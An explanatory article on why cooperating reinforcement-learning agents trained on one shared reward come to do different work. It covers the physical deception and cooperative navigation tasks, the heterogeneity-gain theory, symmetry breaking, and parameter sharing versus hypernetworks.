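# Why cooperating agents trained on one shared reward can learn different policies, and what the difference shows

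## What does it mean for agents to share an objective and still differ?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that studies how several programs, or agents, learn by trial and error to act in a shared world. Much of the research uses small simulated games. In one of them, three agents move around a flat field with two landmarks, a goal and a decoy. Two of the agents, the defenders, can tell which landmark is the goal. The third, the adversary, cannot, and it scores higher the closer it gets to the goal. The defenders score well when one of them is near the goal and the adversary is far from it. Both defenders always receive the same score, and training pushes both of them to raise it.

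Two agents that share one score can still learn to behave differently. One defender may learn to sit on the goal while the other learns to sit on the decoy, so that the adversary finds a defender at each landmark and cannot work out the goal from where they stand. The two defenders would then do different things in the same situation. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (July 2026), Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues translated trained defenders into logical rules and measured a difference in the actions that the two defenders' rules prescribe. They conjectured that the most likely reason is that the defenders develop complementary strategies, for example by each covering a different landmark.

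### The basic terms

In these games, an agent is a small neural network that steers one dot on the field. At each time step it receives an observation, a list of numbers describing the part of the world it has access to, and picks an action. Its policy is the rule that maps each observation *o* to an action, or to a probability π(*a* | *o*) for each action *a*.

Reinforcement learning improves a policy without showing the agent correct answers. The agent acts, the simulation returns a number (the reward), and the learning algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. The algorithm tries to maximize the total reward over time, with later rewards weighted a little less than earlier ones: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number below 1. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, set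 γ to 0.95, so a reward ten steps away counts about 60% as much as an immediate one.

A shared reward is one number, computed from what the whole team does, that every member's training tries to increase. For two defenders with policies π₁ and π₂ the quantity to maximise is

J(π₁, π₂) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where E stands for the average over starting positions and chance events. Both defenders climb the same J, but each can change only its own policy. To share an objective is to share the function J. Nothing in that definition requires the two policies inside the brackets to be equal.

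A role is the part of the team's task that one agent regularly does, such as guarding the goal. Two roles, A and B, are complementary if the team's return is higher when one agent does A and the other does B than when both do A or both do B. In symbols, V(A, B) exceeds both V(A, A) and V(B, B), where V is the team's return.

Most of the relevant experiments use centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, an extra network called the critic takes in information from all the agents and estimates the expected return. The algorithm uses that estimate to correct each agent's policy network, the actor, which receives only its own agent's observation. After training, the actors run without the critic. In MADDPG, the method of Lowe and colleagues, each agent has its own critic. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) describes MAPPO for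 teams with a common reward, where all agents use one central critic. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) adds that they may also share one actor. No coordinator assigns landmarks after training, so if the defenders divide the work, the division has to come from their policies and from what each of them observes.

### Two tasks that recur

The game with the decoy is the physical deception task, and the Farama Foundation maintains its current software version, called Simple Adversary. According to the Farama Foundation's *Simple Adversary*, an episode lasts 25 time steps by default, and each agent can move left, right, up or down, or do nothing. (Veronese and colleagues list only the four moves.) At the start of each episode, the simulation places the agents and landmarks at random in a square and picks one of the two landmarks at random as the goal.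 Agents can pass through one another.

A defender observes ten numbers: the horizontal and vertical offsets from itself to the goal, to each of the two landmarks, to the adversary and to the other defender. The adversary observes only eight because it doesn't observe its offset to the goal.

Published descriptions of the reward are loose about its sign. Lowe and colleagues, for instance, write that the defenders are "penalized based on the adversary distance to the target", which could suggest that distance hurts them. The formula in Farama Foundation's *Source code for pettingzoo.mpe.simple_adversary.simple_adversary* settles the matter. At each step both defenders receive

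(adversary's distance to the goal) − (distance to the goal of whichever defender is nearer).

If the nearer defender is 0.1 from the goal and the adversary is 0.9 from it, each defender gets 0.8. The adversary gets the negative of its own distance, −0.9. The formula doesn't include the decoy, so standing on it can raise the defenders' reward only by changing where the adversary goes.

In physical deception, only the defenders cooperate, and the Farama Foundation's *MPE* overview classifies the task, which it calls Simple Adversary, as adversarial. The adversary has its own reward and usually learns at the same time as the defenders, so the best pair of defender policies depends partly on an opponent that is also changing.

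Cooperative navigation, called Simple Spread in the Farama Foundation's software, has no adversary and no hidden information. Three agents must cover three landmarks between them without colliding. The field, the five actions and the 25 steps are the same as in physical deception, but here the agents are solid. In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (Matiisen, Labash and colleagues, 2018), each agent observes 14 numbers: its own velocity and position, and the offsets to all the landmarks and to both other agents. The team's reward falls by the distance from each landmark to the nearest agent, and by a further point for each collision. Every landmark therefore has its own term in the reward, unlike the decoy in physical deception. The task does not explicitly assign landmarks to agents, as *Coding for Distributed Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes.

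The reward in cooperative navigation is fully shared only in some versions. In Farama Foundation's *Simple Spread*, all agents receive the same reward for distances, but only the agents that collide receive a collision penalty. The two parts have equal weight by default, so each agent's reward is partly private. Setting the weight of the private part to zero makes the reward fully shared but removes the collision penalty.

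### Four things that "different" can mean

Two trained defenders can differ in their networks' weights, in the internal representations those networks form, in the actions they take in the same situation, or in the work they do over an episode. These kinds of difference are easy to confuse, but the two defenders show that agents can differ in one way without differing in another.

Two agents can have different weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and still behave identically. The policy networks of Lowe and colleagues had layers of 64 units. If the units within a layer of one defender's network are shuffled, and each unit keeps its incoming and outgoing connections, the table of weights looks quite different but the network still turns every observation into the same action. A single layer of that size allows about 10⁸⁹ such orderings. Two defenders that start from separate random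 weights will practically never end up with matching ones, so unequal weights are very weak evidence of unequal behaviour. Two networks with the same architecture and the same weights do have the same policy, unless one of their inputs is a label identifying the agent.

Internal representations are the values that a network's hidden units take as it turns an observation into an action. A hidden layer can hold information that never reaches the output. Matiisen and colleagues fitted a linear readout to the networks of agents trained on cooperative navigation to predict which landmark another agent would end up covering. Predictions from the first hidden layer were right 50 to 70% of the time, while predictions from the agent's own actions were right about a third of the time, which is chance with three landmarks. So two defenders could make identical moves even if only one of them has a hidden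 layer that encodes where its partner is heading.

A network may also rely on some of its inputs more than others. Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022) give an example from physical deception in *MAVIPER*, where they distilled trained defenders into small decision trees. When they grew the two trees jointly, each relied most often on the position of a different target, but when they grew them separately, both relied mostly on the goal. The first result suggests a division of the work, but it describes the trees, and the inputs they relied on changed with the way they were grown even though the networks they imitated stayed the same.

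Two policies differ if there is some observation *o* for which they give different actions or different probabilities. A fair comparison therefore gives both policies the same observation. At any given moment of an episode, the defenders usually stand in different places, and since their observations consist of offsets from their own position, they receive different numbers. If one moves left while the other moves right at that moment, this doesn't show whether their policies differ. (In physical deception, both defenders can receive the same observation during an episode, because all ten numbers agree when they stand on the same point.) When policies give probabilities, the comparison has to be between those probabilities rather than the actions chosen. Two defenders that each go left or right with equal probability will move in different directions half the time, even though they have the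 same policy.

In these tasks, the work each agent did over an episode means which landmark it covered, but researchers define "covered" differently. Milani and colleagues count a target as covered if a defender comes close to it for at least one time step, while Matiisen and colleagues look only at the last time step. Researchers also do not always distinguish work from policy. In *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) write of grouping agents with "similar roles or policies", as if the two were interchangeable.

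Agents with the same policy can still do different work. Suppose the two defenders carry exact copies of a network that finds the pairing of defenders with landmarks that requires the least total travel, then sends each defender to its own landmark in that pairing. The observation contains everything this rule needs. If the goal is at (−0.5, 0) and the decoy at (0.5, 0), with one defender at (−0.2, 0.3) and the other at (0.4, −0.1), sending the first to the goal and the second to the decoy takes 0.57 units of travel in total. The opposite pairing takes 1.67, so both networks choose the first, and the defenders cover different landmarks even though their policies are identical. If they swapped starting places, they would swap landmarks too. Over many episodes each would guard the goal about half the time, so neither has a role in the sense of a job it regularly does.

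Conversely, agents can have different policies and still do the same job. Suppose both defenders always head for the goal, but one moves sideways until it is directly above or below the goal and then moves vertically, while the other moves vertically first. Whenever the goal lies diagonally from them, they choose different actions in the same situation, so a measure of disagreement between their policies would be high. Yet both go to the goal and leave the decoy unoccupied.

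Lowe and colleagues report that defenders trained with MADDPG covered both landmarks about 94% of the time. This is good evidence that the team divides the work within an episode, but it doesn't show whether the defenders' policies differ. One defender might always take the goal, or the two might be identical and follow the least-travel rule. Because the simulation redraws the goal every episode, a lasting preference could also take different forms. A defender might always go to the goal, or always to the landmark listed first in its observations, whether or not that landmark is the goal. We could tell these possibilities apart only with a record of which defender went where in each episode.

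Veronese and colleagues compared the actions that agents take in the same situation. They suggest that the actions differ because each defender does different work, covering its own landmark. But two defenders taking different routes to the same goal would also differ in this comparison, so their explanation needs separate evidence.

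## When does a shared reward favour dividing the work?

A shared reward favours dividing the work if the best team whose agents do different things earns more than the best team whose agents all do the same thing. Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, worked out which rewards have this property. It depends on how the reward combines the agents' contributions to each task, and on how it then combines the results across tasks.

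### Effort and the heterogeneity gain

Suppose N agents divide their effort among M tasks. Each agent's efforts are nonnegative and add up to at most 1. Effort is an abstract quantity that the environment computes, such as the share of a commander's troops sent to one battlefield or a measure of how close a robot is to a goal.

An inner operator T turns all the agents' efforts on one task into a score for that task. An outer operator U then combines the task scores into the team reward:

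R = U( T(efforts on task 1), …, T(efforts on task M) ).

Both operators are symmetric, so it doesn't matter which agent supplies which effort, and raising an input never lowers either operator's value. If T = max, only the largest effort on a task counts, so one fully committed agent is enough. If T = min, only the smallest effort counts, so every agent has to contribute. The team's reward is the score of its lowest-scoring task if U = min, and of its highest-scoring task if U = max.

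The heterogeneity gain is

ΔR = R_het − R_hom,

where R_hom is the best reward the team can get if all agents must split their effort in the same way, and R_het is the best it can get if each agent may choose its own split. ΔR cannot be negative, because agents that are free to differ are also free to be alike.

The definition compares the work agents do, not their policies, and agents with identical policies can do different work. A positive gain is therefore a reason for agents to do different work, whether or not their policies differ.

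### Two agents and two tasks

Suppose two agents each divide one unit of effort between two tasks. Let T = max, so a task's score is the larger of the two efforts put into it, and U = min, so the team earns the lower of the two task scores. If both agents put *c* into the first task and 1 − *c* into the second, the scores are *c* and 1 − *c*, and the team earns at most 1/2. If each agent puts all its effort into a different task, both scores are 1 and the team earns 1, which is 1/2 more than the best it can do when both agents divide their effort the same way.

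With U = mean and T = max, the two specialists again earn 1. Agents with the same split earn the average of *c* and 1 − *c*, which is 1/2 for any *c*. The gain is the same as before, but agents that must act alike can now reach their best reward more easily, because every split earns 1/2, whereas under U = min only the even split does.

When U = min and T = mean, the reward is the lower of the two task scores. The scores add up to 1 if the agents use their whole budgets, so the reward is at most 1/2. Two specialists reach 1/2, but two agents that each divide their effort evenly do too, so the gain is zero.

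That result changes if each agent must put all its effort into one task. If both pick the same task, the other task scores 0 and the team earns 0. When they pick different tasks, each task scores 1/2 and the team earns 1/2. Dividing the work now gains the team 1/2, but only because an agent cannot split its effort between tasks.

In the all-or-nothing version, two agents with the same policy could each choose a task by tossing a coin. They would choose different tasks half the time and receive an average reward of 1/4. R_hom excludes this possibility because it covers only agents that make the same choice, so ΔR can overstate how much reward a team loses by giving every agent the same policy.

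### Why curvature decides

Amir and colleagues generalise these cases with a property called Schur-convexity. A function is Schur-convex if its value never falls when its inputs become more unequal while their total stays fixed, and Schur-concave if its value never rises. The maximum is Schur-convex and the minimum is Schur-concave. For example, moving from efforts of (1/2, 1/2) to (1, 0) raises the maximum from 1/2 to 1 and lowers the minimum from 1/2 to 0. The mean is both, because it depends only on the total.

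Here, one list of numbers is more unequal than another with the same total if, for every *k*, its *k* largest entries add up to at least as much as the other list's *k* largest. A function is strictly Schur-convex if it always gives the more unequal of two lists a higher value, unless the lists hold the same numbers in a different order.

Amir and colleagues prove three theorems for at least two agents, at least two tasks and effort that agents can divide freely.

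- **Theorem 3.1.** Suppose T is strictly Schur-convex for every task, and U rises whenever any task score rises. Then the heterogeneity gain is positive, unless every best same-split allocation puts all agents entirely on one task.
- **Theorem 3.2.** If T is Schur-concave for every task, the gain is zero, whatever U is.
- **Theorem 3.3.** Suppose task scores are never negative, a task that receives no effort scores 0, and the scores always add up to the same constant. If U is strictly Schur-convex, the gain is zero.

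The proof of Theorem 3.1 starts from the best allocation in which all agents split their effort the same way. It keeps the total effort on each task fixed but lets individual agents concentrate on fewer tasks. The efforts within a task become more unequal, which raises the task's score and therefore the team reward. The proof of Theorem 3.2 instead starts from any allocation and replaces each agent's effort on a task with the team's average effort on that task. Under a Schur-concave T, no score falls. An all-or-nothing agent cannot supply an average effort, which is why the theorem did not rule out a gain in the last example. Under the conditions of Theorem 3.3, the team does best by putting the whole constant onto one task, and agents that all act the same way can do that.

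A two-agent example shows the exception in Theorem 3.1. Let T add up the squares of the agents' efforts on each task, which makes it strictly Schur-convex, and let U add up the square roots of the task scores. Two agents that split their effort the same way earn √2, about 1.41, whatever the split, while two specialists on separate tasks earn 2. If U adds up the plain scores instead, the specialists still earn 2, but so do two agents that both put everything into the first task, so the gain disappears even though T is unchanged. Specialists do better only when the reward favours covering several tasks as well as concentrating effort.

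Theorem 3.1 does not literally cover U = min, because the minimum stays put when only a higher score rises. Nor does it cover T = max for three or more agents, since the maximum can stay the same while the other efforts become more unequal. Amir and colleagues therefore derived the gains for min, mean and max one by one. With at least as many agents as tasks, they are:

| | T = min | T = mean | T = max |
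|---|---|---|---|
| **U = min** | 0 | 0 if divisible; ⌊N/M⌋/N if all-or-nothing | (M − 1)/M if divisible; 1 if all-or-nothing |
| **U = mean** | 0 | 0 | (M − 1)/M |
| **U = max** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Here ⌊N/M⌋ is N/M rounded down.

Two standard games show the difference that T makes. In the team version of Colonel Blotto, several commanders spread troops over battlefields, and the team takes a battlefield if its total force there exceeds the opponent's. One commander sending 100 troops has the same effect as two sending 50 each, so the gain is zero. In level-based foraging, agents move around a grid and collect food. If one agent is enough to collect any item, agents that all go to the same cell collect one item per step between them, while agents that spread out can collect one each.

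### Do trained agents follow the theory?

Amir and colleagues tested the theory by using MAPPO to train two kinds of team, one with a separate network for each agent and one with a single network shared by all agents. They measured the gain as the separate-network team's reward minus the shared-network team's reward. Unlike ΔR, this measured gain can be negative, because separate networks can fail to learn something that a shared network learns.

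The simplest tests were one-step games with four agents, four tasks and nothing to observe. In the divisible version, the two rewards with a predicted gain of 0.75 produced slightly smaller gains, 0.690 and 0.722. In the all-or-nothing version, every measured gain matched its prediction.

In Multi-goal-capture, two agents steer towards two goals. An agent's effort on one goal is its distance to the other goal divided by the sum of its distances to both, so effort is 1 at the goal and 1/2 at the midpoint. In 2v2 Tag, two learning agents chase two scripted escapees among obstacles, and a chaser's effort on an escapee is 0 until it catches that escapee and 1 afterwards. In the football drill, two learning agents play against a scripted opponent, and the tasks are to attend to the ball and to the opponent. The drill's reward also includes an ordinary football term for moving the ball towards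 the goal and keeping the opponent away from it, so the theory covers only part of the reward.

The final gains, each with its standard deviation over six to nine training runs, were:

| U, T | Four-task game, divisible | Four-task game, all-or-nothing | Multi-goal-capture | 2v2 Tag | Football |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| min, max | 0.690 ± 0.026 | 1.0 ± 0.0 | 0.21 ± 0.03 | 3.47 ± 0.23 | 1.76 ± 0.72 |
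| mean, max | 0.722 ± 0.002 | 0.75 ± 0.0 | 0.12 ± 0.09 | 0.36 ± 1.44 | 1.18 ± 0.11 |
| min, mean | 0.000 ± 0.001 | 0.25 ± 0.0 | 0.01 ± 0.02 | 1.68 ± 0.24 | not tested |
| mean, mean | 0.000 ± 0.000 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | −0.02 ± 0.06 | 0.01 ± 0.07 |
| min, min | −0.003 ± 0.002 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.02 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | −0.08 ± 0.73 |

The four remaining combinations have a predicted gain of zero, and their measured gains in the first four experiments were between −0.30 and 0.03. The sizes of the gains cannot be compared across columns because Tag, for example, gives a reward at every time step.

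The pattern fits the theory well. The most informative row is U = min with T = mean, where the theory predicts a gain for all-or-nothing effort and none for divisible effort. The gain appears in the all-or-nothing game and in Tag, but not in the divisible game or Multi-goal-capture. The evidence is weaker for U = mean with T = max in Tag, where the standard deviation is four times the gain. Amir and colleagues count this result as a success, but with nine runs and that much variation, a gain of 0.36 can't be distinguished from zero.

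The 0.75 gain in the all-or-nothing game is an advantage over agents that all choose alike. The highest possible reward is 1, so the team with the shared network earned at most 0.25, which is what four agents earn if they all pick the same task. Four agents that picked tasks at random would cover about 68% of them on average and earn 0.68, so a shared policy that randomised would have closed more than half of the gap.

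In Multi-goal-capture, the gain was larger under U = min than under U = mean, although the static theory predicts equal gains. Amir and colleagues attribute the difference to learning. Under U = min, agents with a shared network do best by steering to the midpoint between the goals, but they seldom learn to do this. Under U = mean, many shared policies are equally good. The agents in this experiment could not observe each other, and the gain shrank when Amir and colleagues allowed them to.

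### Searching for rewards that favour specialists

Amir and colleagues also developed an algorithm, Heterogeneity Gain Parameter Search (HetGPS), that adjusts the reward to make the measured gain as large as possible. It runs a team with separate networks and a team with a shared network in the same environment and computes the difference between their returns. Because the simulator is differentiable, HetGPS can calculate how changing each reward parameter would affect that difference, and it adjusts the parameters to increase it. Both teams keep training as the reward changes.

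In Multi-goal-capture, the parameters controlled the curvature of T and U. For one set of runs, each operator was a weighted average in which an input *x* had a weight proportional to e^(t*x). This is the mean at t = 0, and it approaches the maximum as t rises and the minimum as t falls. HetGPS started with both operators at the mean, then raised t for the inner operator, T, and lowered it for the outer one, U, which is the combination the theory favours. It did the same with a second family of operators, which add up powers of their inputs. Even when Amir and colleagues started the search from the opposite combination, with t = −5 for T and 5 for U, the parameters reached about 23 and −17 after 100 million time steps.

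The exact end points of the search mean little, because the theoretical bound on the gain levels off as t grows. For two agents, two tasks and an outer operator U whose parameter is at or below zero, the gain is at least e^t/(e^t + 1) − 1/2, where t is the inner operator's parameter. That bound is 0.23 at t = 1 and 0.49 at t = 5, close to its ceiling of 1/2. The search results are consistent with the theory, but the search adjusted only two parameters, in an environment where earlier experiments had already found a gain for the same kind of reward.

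### The two recurring tasks

In cooperative navigation, the shared reward subtracts each landmark's distance to the nearest agent. If we treat closeness as effort, T is the maximum over agents and U is a sum over landmarks, so this part of the reward has the same form as U = mean with T = max. The match isn't exact, because an agent doesn't have a fixed amount of closeness to divide among landmarks, but it faces a similar limit because it can't stand on two landmarks at once.

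Suppose the three landmarks form a triangle with sides of length 1. If all three agents stand at the same point, their best position is the centre, where the three distances add up to 1.73 and the reward is −1.73 per step. With one agent on each landmark, the reward is 0. Any penalty for collisions lowers the reward for crowding further. The reward thus strongly favours one agent per landmark, but it is the same for all six ways of assigning the agents to the landmarks.

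In physical deception, the defenders' shared reward is the adversary's distance to the goal minus the nearer defender's distance. If the adversary's movements were fixed in advance, one defender at the goal would earn the highest possible reward, wherever the other stood. The reward would be the same if both went to the goal, so dividing the work would gain nothing.

The second defender is useful at the decoy because the adversary has to infer the goal from the defenders' movements, as *Coding for Distributed Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* notes. Suppose the landmarks are 1 apart and all three agents have had time to reach their positions. If both defenders stand at the same point, an adversary that follows them ends up as far from the goal as they are, and their reward is 0. If they stand on different landmarks in a way that reveals nothing about the goal, the adversary has to treat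 either landmark as equally likely to be the goal. Wherever it stands, its distance to the goal averages at least 1/2, while the nearer defender's distance is 0. Splitting up therefore raises the defenders' average reward by at least 1/2 per step compared with standing together.

In physical deception, the reward favours splitting up only if the adversary responds to the defenders' positions, although the Farama Foundation's *Simple Adversary* documentation presents splitting up as a direct consequence of the reward. Amir and colleagues' theorems do not cover such a response. Their analysis of Colonel Blotto includes an opponent, but its strategy is fixed, so they can build it into T. The adversary in physical deception learns, and its actions depend on how the defenders are positioned together.

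The adversary's response also limits which divisions of the work are useful. The Farama Foundation's source code lists the defenders in a fixed order in the adversary's observation, so the adversary can tell them apart. If the first defender always went to the goal, an adversary that had learned this could follow that defender, and the defenders' reward would fall back to 0. A first defender that always went to the landmark listed first would not reveal the goal, because the goal is equally likely to be either landmark. Two identical defenders that minimised their total travel would not reveal it either, because that rule ignores which landmark is the goal. The task therefore rewards covering both landmarks, but this alone does not require the defenders to have different policies.

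### A possible gain and a learned one

Amir and colleagues' theorems cover only the reward, so they leave open how an environment's transition dynamics, the rules by which actions change its state, affect the value of diversity. The researchers acknowledge that agents may benefit from differing purely because of how the state changes. Physical deception is an example, because the adversary's behaviour is part of the dynamics from the defenders' side. They also note that some problems, such as several robots handling an object together, may not fit the framework of efforts and tasks. The theory assumes that agents are interchangeable, so it does not cover teams whose members have different abilities, where the need for different behaviour is often obvious.

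A learning algorithm will not necessarily find a positive gain even when one exists, and training separate networks can even be a handicap. In a game with eight agents and eight tasks, where the team earned 1 only if all eight agents chose the same task, the measured gain was −0.75 ± 0.5 because the separate networks needed more training to agree on a task than the experiment allowed.

Agents can fail to learn to divide the work even when doing so would help, as happened in a simulated soccer experiment. In *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024) trained teams of physically identical players on a shared reward, against scripted opponents. In some teams, players had to behave identically in identical situations. In others, they could differ without limit, and in the rest, a preset amount of difference was added to a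 common policy. In five-a-side matches with kicking, the teams with a preset amount of difference did best, and a goalkeeper emerged among them. The teams that could differ without limit failed to solve the task, although nothing prevented them from adopting the same roles. Bettini and colleagues attribute the failure to slow learning and to the players' inability to share skills that they all needed. They used only three training runs per condition, so the ranking is less certain than the theory.

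## How does training turn identical agents into specialists?

If a reward favours specialists and every agent starts out alike, the team gets the same reward whichever agent takes which job. Training can still settle on one assignment, and a game with two agents and two actions is enough to show how.

### How a small difference grows

Tessera, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *HyperMARL*, use what they call the Specialisation Game. Two agents each choose action A or B without seeing the other's choice. Both receive 1 if their actions differ and 0.5 if they match. If the first agent chooses A with probability *p* and the second with probability *q*, the expected reward is

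Consider two agents that independently choose between tasks A and B, where the first chooses A with probability p and the second with probability q. If they share a reward of 1 for choosing different tasks and 0.5 for choosing the same task, their expected reward is J = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q + 0.5[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] = 0.5 + 0.5(p + q) − pq.

Policy-gradient methods such as MAPPO adjust each agent's probabilities in the direction that raises J. The slope of J is 0.5 − *q* in *p* and 0.5 − *p* in *q*. The first agent therefore learns to choose A more often if the second chooses it less than half the time, and less often if the second chooses it more than half the time.

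When both agents choose A exactly half the time, both slopes are zero and the expected reward is 0.75, but this point is not a local maximum. If *x* = *p* − 0.5 and *y* = *q* − 0.5, the expected reward is 0.75 − *xy*, which is above 0.75 when the agents favour different actions and below it when they favour the same one. A training step of size η changes *x* by −η*y* and *y* by −η*x*. Each step therefore multiplies the difference *x* − *y* by 1 + η, so any difference between the agents grows, and multiplies the sum *x* + *y* by 1 − η, so any preference they share shrinks.

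With η = 0.1, *p* = 0.51 and *q* = 0.50, the gap of 0.01 grows by 10% per step. After about 49 steps, the first agent always chooses A and the second always chooses B. If *p* had started at 0.49, they would have ended up in the opposite roles. Both outcomes earn 1, so chance decides between two equally good assignments. Researchers call this symmetry breaking. Real training adjusts a network's weights instead of the probabilities, which in this game changes how fast the agents split but not the direction in which each probability moves.

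*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022) generalises the result to games in which all players receive the same reward. When all players must use the same strategy, the best such strategy is a Nash equilibrium, so no player can gain by changing alone. In the Specialisation Game, for example, an agent whose partner tosses a fair coin earns 0.75 whatever it does. The paper also proves that, outside some degenerate games, allowing players to differ stops a local optimum among identical strategies from being a local optimum if and only if at least one player is randomising. A team of coin-tossing agents is therefore stable only while its members all use the same strategy.

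Separate networks usually differ from the start because each begins with its own random weights. Even exact copies would soon become different, because the algorithm estimates the slopes from actions that each agent draws at random. Suppose both agents start with a 0.5 probability of choosing A, and the algorithm compares each reward with the average reward of 0.75. If the first agent draws A and the second draws B, the reward is above average, so the algorithm makes each agent more likely to repeat its own action. If both draw A, the reward is below average, and both become less likely to choose A by the same amount, so they stay identical until their draws differ.

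*Why do policy gradient methods work so well in cooperative MARL?* (2022), by Fu, Yu and colleagues, analyses a permutation game in which N agents each choose one of N actions and earn a reward of 1 only if all their actions differ. The game has N! optimal assignments of actions to agents, which is 24 for four agents and about 21 trillion for sixteen. According to Fu and colleagues, policy-gradient training converges to one of these assignments under mild assumptions, and which one can depend heavily on the policies' starting weights. We should therefore expect agents to swap jobs when researchers repeat a training run with a new random seed.

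Value-decomposition methods handle this kind of tie badly. They learn separate scores for each agent's actions and require that the team's best combination be the one in which every agent picks its own highest-scoring action. Fu and colleagues prove that no such scores can represent the two-agent permutation game. If an agent scored action 1 above action 2, its best combination with action 1 would need a higher value than its best combination with action 2, but both are worth 1. If both agents scored their two actions equally, all four combinations would have the same value, but two of them are worth 0.

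### One network for every agent

Many researchers train one network to act for all the agents, which is called parameter sharing. It is efficient because every agent's experience improves the same weights. But if the network doesn't receive an agent ID, two agents with the same observation have the same policy, so *p* equals *q* in the Specialisation Game. The expected reward is then 0.75 − (*p* − 0.5)². Without an ID, a shared network can therefore earn at most 0.75, which it gets from the even mixture that was unstable for separate networks.

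Tessera and colleagues tested larger teams on a repeated version of the game. Each episode lasts ten steps, and at each step all agents observe the whole team's previous actions. With *n* agents and *n* actions, each agent receives 1/*k*, where *k* is the number of agents choosing its action. Those *k* agents earn 1 between them, so the average reward is the number of different actions in use divided by *n*. The companion Synchronisation Game reverses the incentives. Each agent receives 1/(*n* − *k* + 1), which reaches the full reward of 1 only when the whole team chooses the same action.

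The average rewards after 10,000 training steps, with 95% confidence intervals over ten runs, were:

| Game | Agents | Separate networks | Shared network | Shared network with ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialisation | 2 | 0.88 ± 0.09 | 0.50 ± 0.00 | 0.64 ± 0.10 |
| | 4 | 0.74 ± 0.08 | 0.25 ± 0.00 | 0.40 ± 0.07 |
| | 8 | 0.68 ± 0.02 | 0.12 ± 0.00 | 0.25 ± 0.03 |
| | 16 | 0.64 ± 0.01 | 0.06 ± 0.00 | 0.13 ± 0.02 |
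| Synchronisation | 2 | 0.83 ± 0.12 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.91 ± 0.09 |
| | 4 | 0.32 ± 0.03 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.67 ± 0.15 |
| | 8 | 0.14 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.54 ± 0.10 |
| | 16 | 0.07 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.55 ± 0.14 |

With two agents, the shared network scored 0.50 in the Specialisation Game, well short of 0.75. To reach 0.75, the agents would have to draw their actions independently at random. Under the payoff rule in the paper's appendix, *n* agents earn 1/*n* when they all choose the same action, and the shared network's four scores match this up to rounding. Tessera and colleagues do not say whether they replaced the random draws with each agent's most probable action during evaluation. Doing so would produce exactly these scores, because identical networks with identical observations have the same most probable action, even if its probability is only 51%.

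Tessera and colleagues conclude from the table that separate networks are better at specialising and shared networks are better at synchronising. The evidence for the first claim is weaker for large teams. Under the payoff rule, agents choosing at random would average 0.75, 0.68, 0.66 and 0.64 in the Specialisation Game for the four team sizes. Teams of two separate networks beat that average, but teams of sixteen only matched it. In the Synchronisation Game, random choice would average 0.75, 0.33, 0.14 and 0.07, and separate networks did no better than this in teams of four or more. Large teams of separate networks seem to have learned very little in either game. Teams of sixteen scored well in the Specialisation Game because it rewards variety even when the choices are random, so their lead over the shared network isn't evidence that they had learned to specialise.

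### Why an agent ID may not be enough

A shared network that receives an agent ID can in principle give each agent a different policy. In a one-shot version of the Specialisation Game with nothing to observe, Tessera and colleagues found that such a network stayed close to the best possible reward as they increased the team to 32 agents. In the repeated version, sixteen agents with IDs scored only 0.13, or about two different actions among the sixteen. The one-shot solution would still have worked, because the agents could have chosen different actions and repeated them.

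Tessera and colleagues offer gradient conflict as the explanation. When two agents receive the same observation but training pushes one to choose A and the other to choose B, both updates change the same weights. Changing the weights that process the observation moves both agents towards the same action, so each update partly undoes the other. Tessera and colleagues measured this conflict by computing the cosine similarity between the agents' gradients, which are the lists of weight changes computed from each agent's experience. The similarity is 1 if two gradients point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

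They then removed the observations, leaving the agent ID as the network's only input. The network did better at every team size, and the similarity between gradients rose from negative to about zero. This fits the explanation, but removing the observations also made the network smaller. With sixteen agents, it shrank from 18,512 adjustable weights to 2,128. Tessera and colleagues partly answer this objection by pointing out that the improvement also appeared in teams of two and four, where the observations are short. Removing observations wouldn't work in general, since most tasks can't be solved without them.

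Their remedy is a hypernetwork, a network whose output is the weights of another network. It takes in only the agent's identity and produces that agent's policy network, which takes in only the observation. Training adjusts the hypernetwork. For each agent, the algorithm averages the changes to the policy network that the agent's experience implies, then converts the average into a change to the hypernetwork, using a factor that depends on the agent's identity and not on the observations. The agents still share what they learn, but noise in one agent's observations is less likely to disturb the others.

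In Dispersion, a simulated task in which four agents collect four pieces of food, shared networks with IDs settled on poor policies, even when trained for twice as long or enlarged to match the hypernetwork's number of weights. Separate networks reached the best policy. The hypernetwork matched their reward and their diversity, which Tessera and colleagues measured as the average difference between the agents' action probabilities. When the hypernetwork received observations as well as identities, performance fell in Dispersion and in a task where 17 agents jointly control a humanoid body. This result is better evidence for gradient conflict than the test without observations, because the policy could still use what the agents observed.

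Results from Blind-Particle Spread, a variant of cooperative navigation, suggest that sharing one network becomes harder as the number of roles grows. Each agent has to go to a landmark of its own colour but cannot observe its own colour, so agents of different colours need different policies. With 30 agents in three equal groups, the shared network with ID scored −430, close to −415 for separate networks and −398 for the hypernetwork. With five equal groups, the shared network fell to −835, while separate networks scored −403 and the hypernetwork −418. These scores are averages over five runs, excluding the highest and lowest quarters. The shared network's scores with five groups varied a lot between runs, with a confidence interval from −1,446 to −534.

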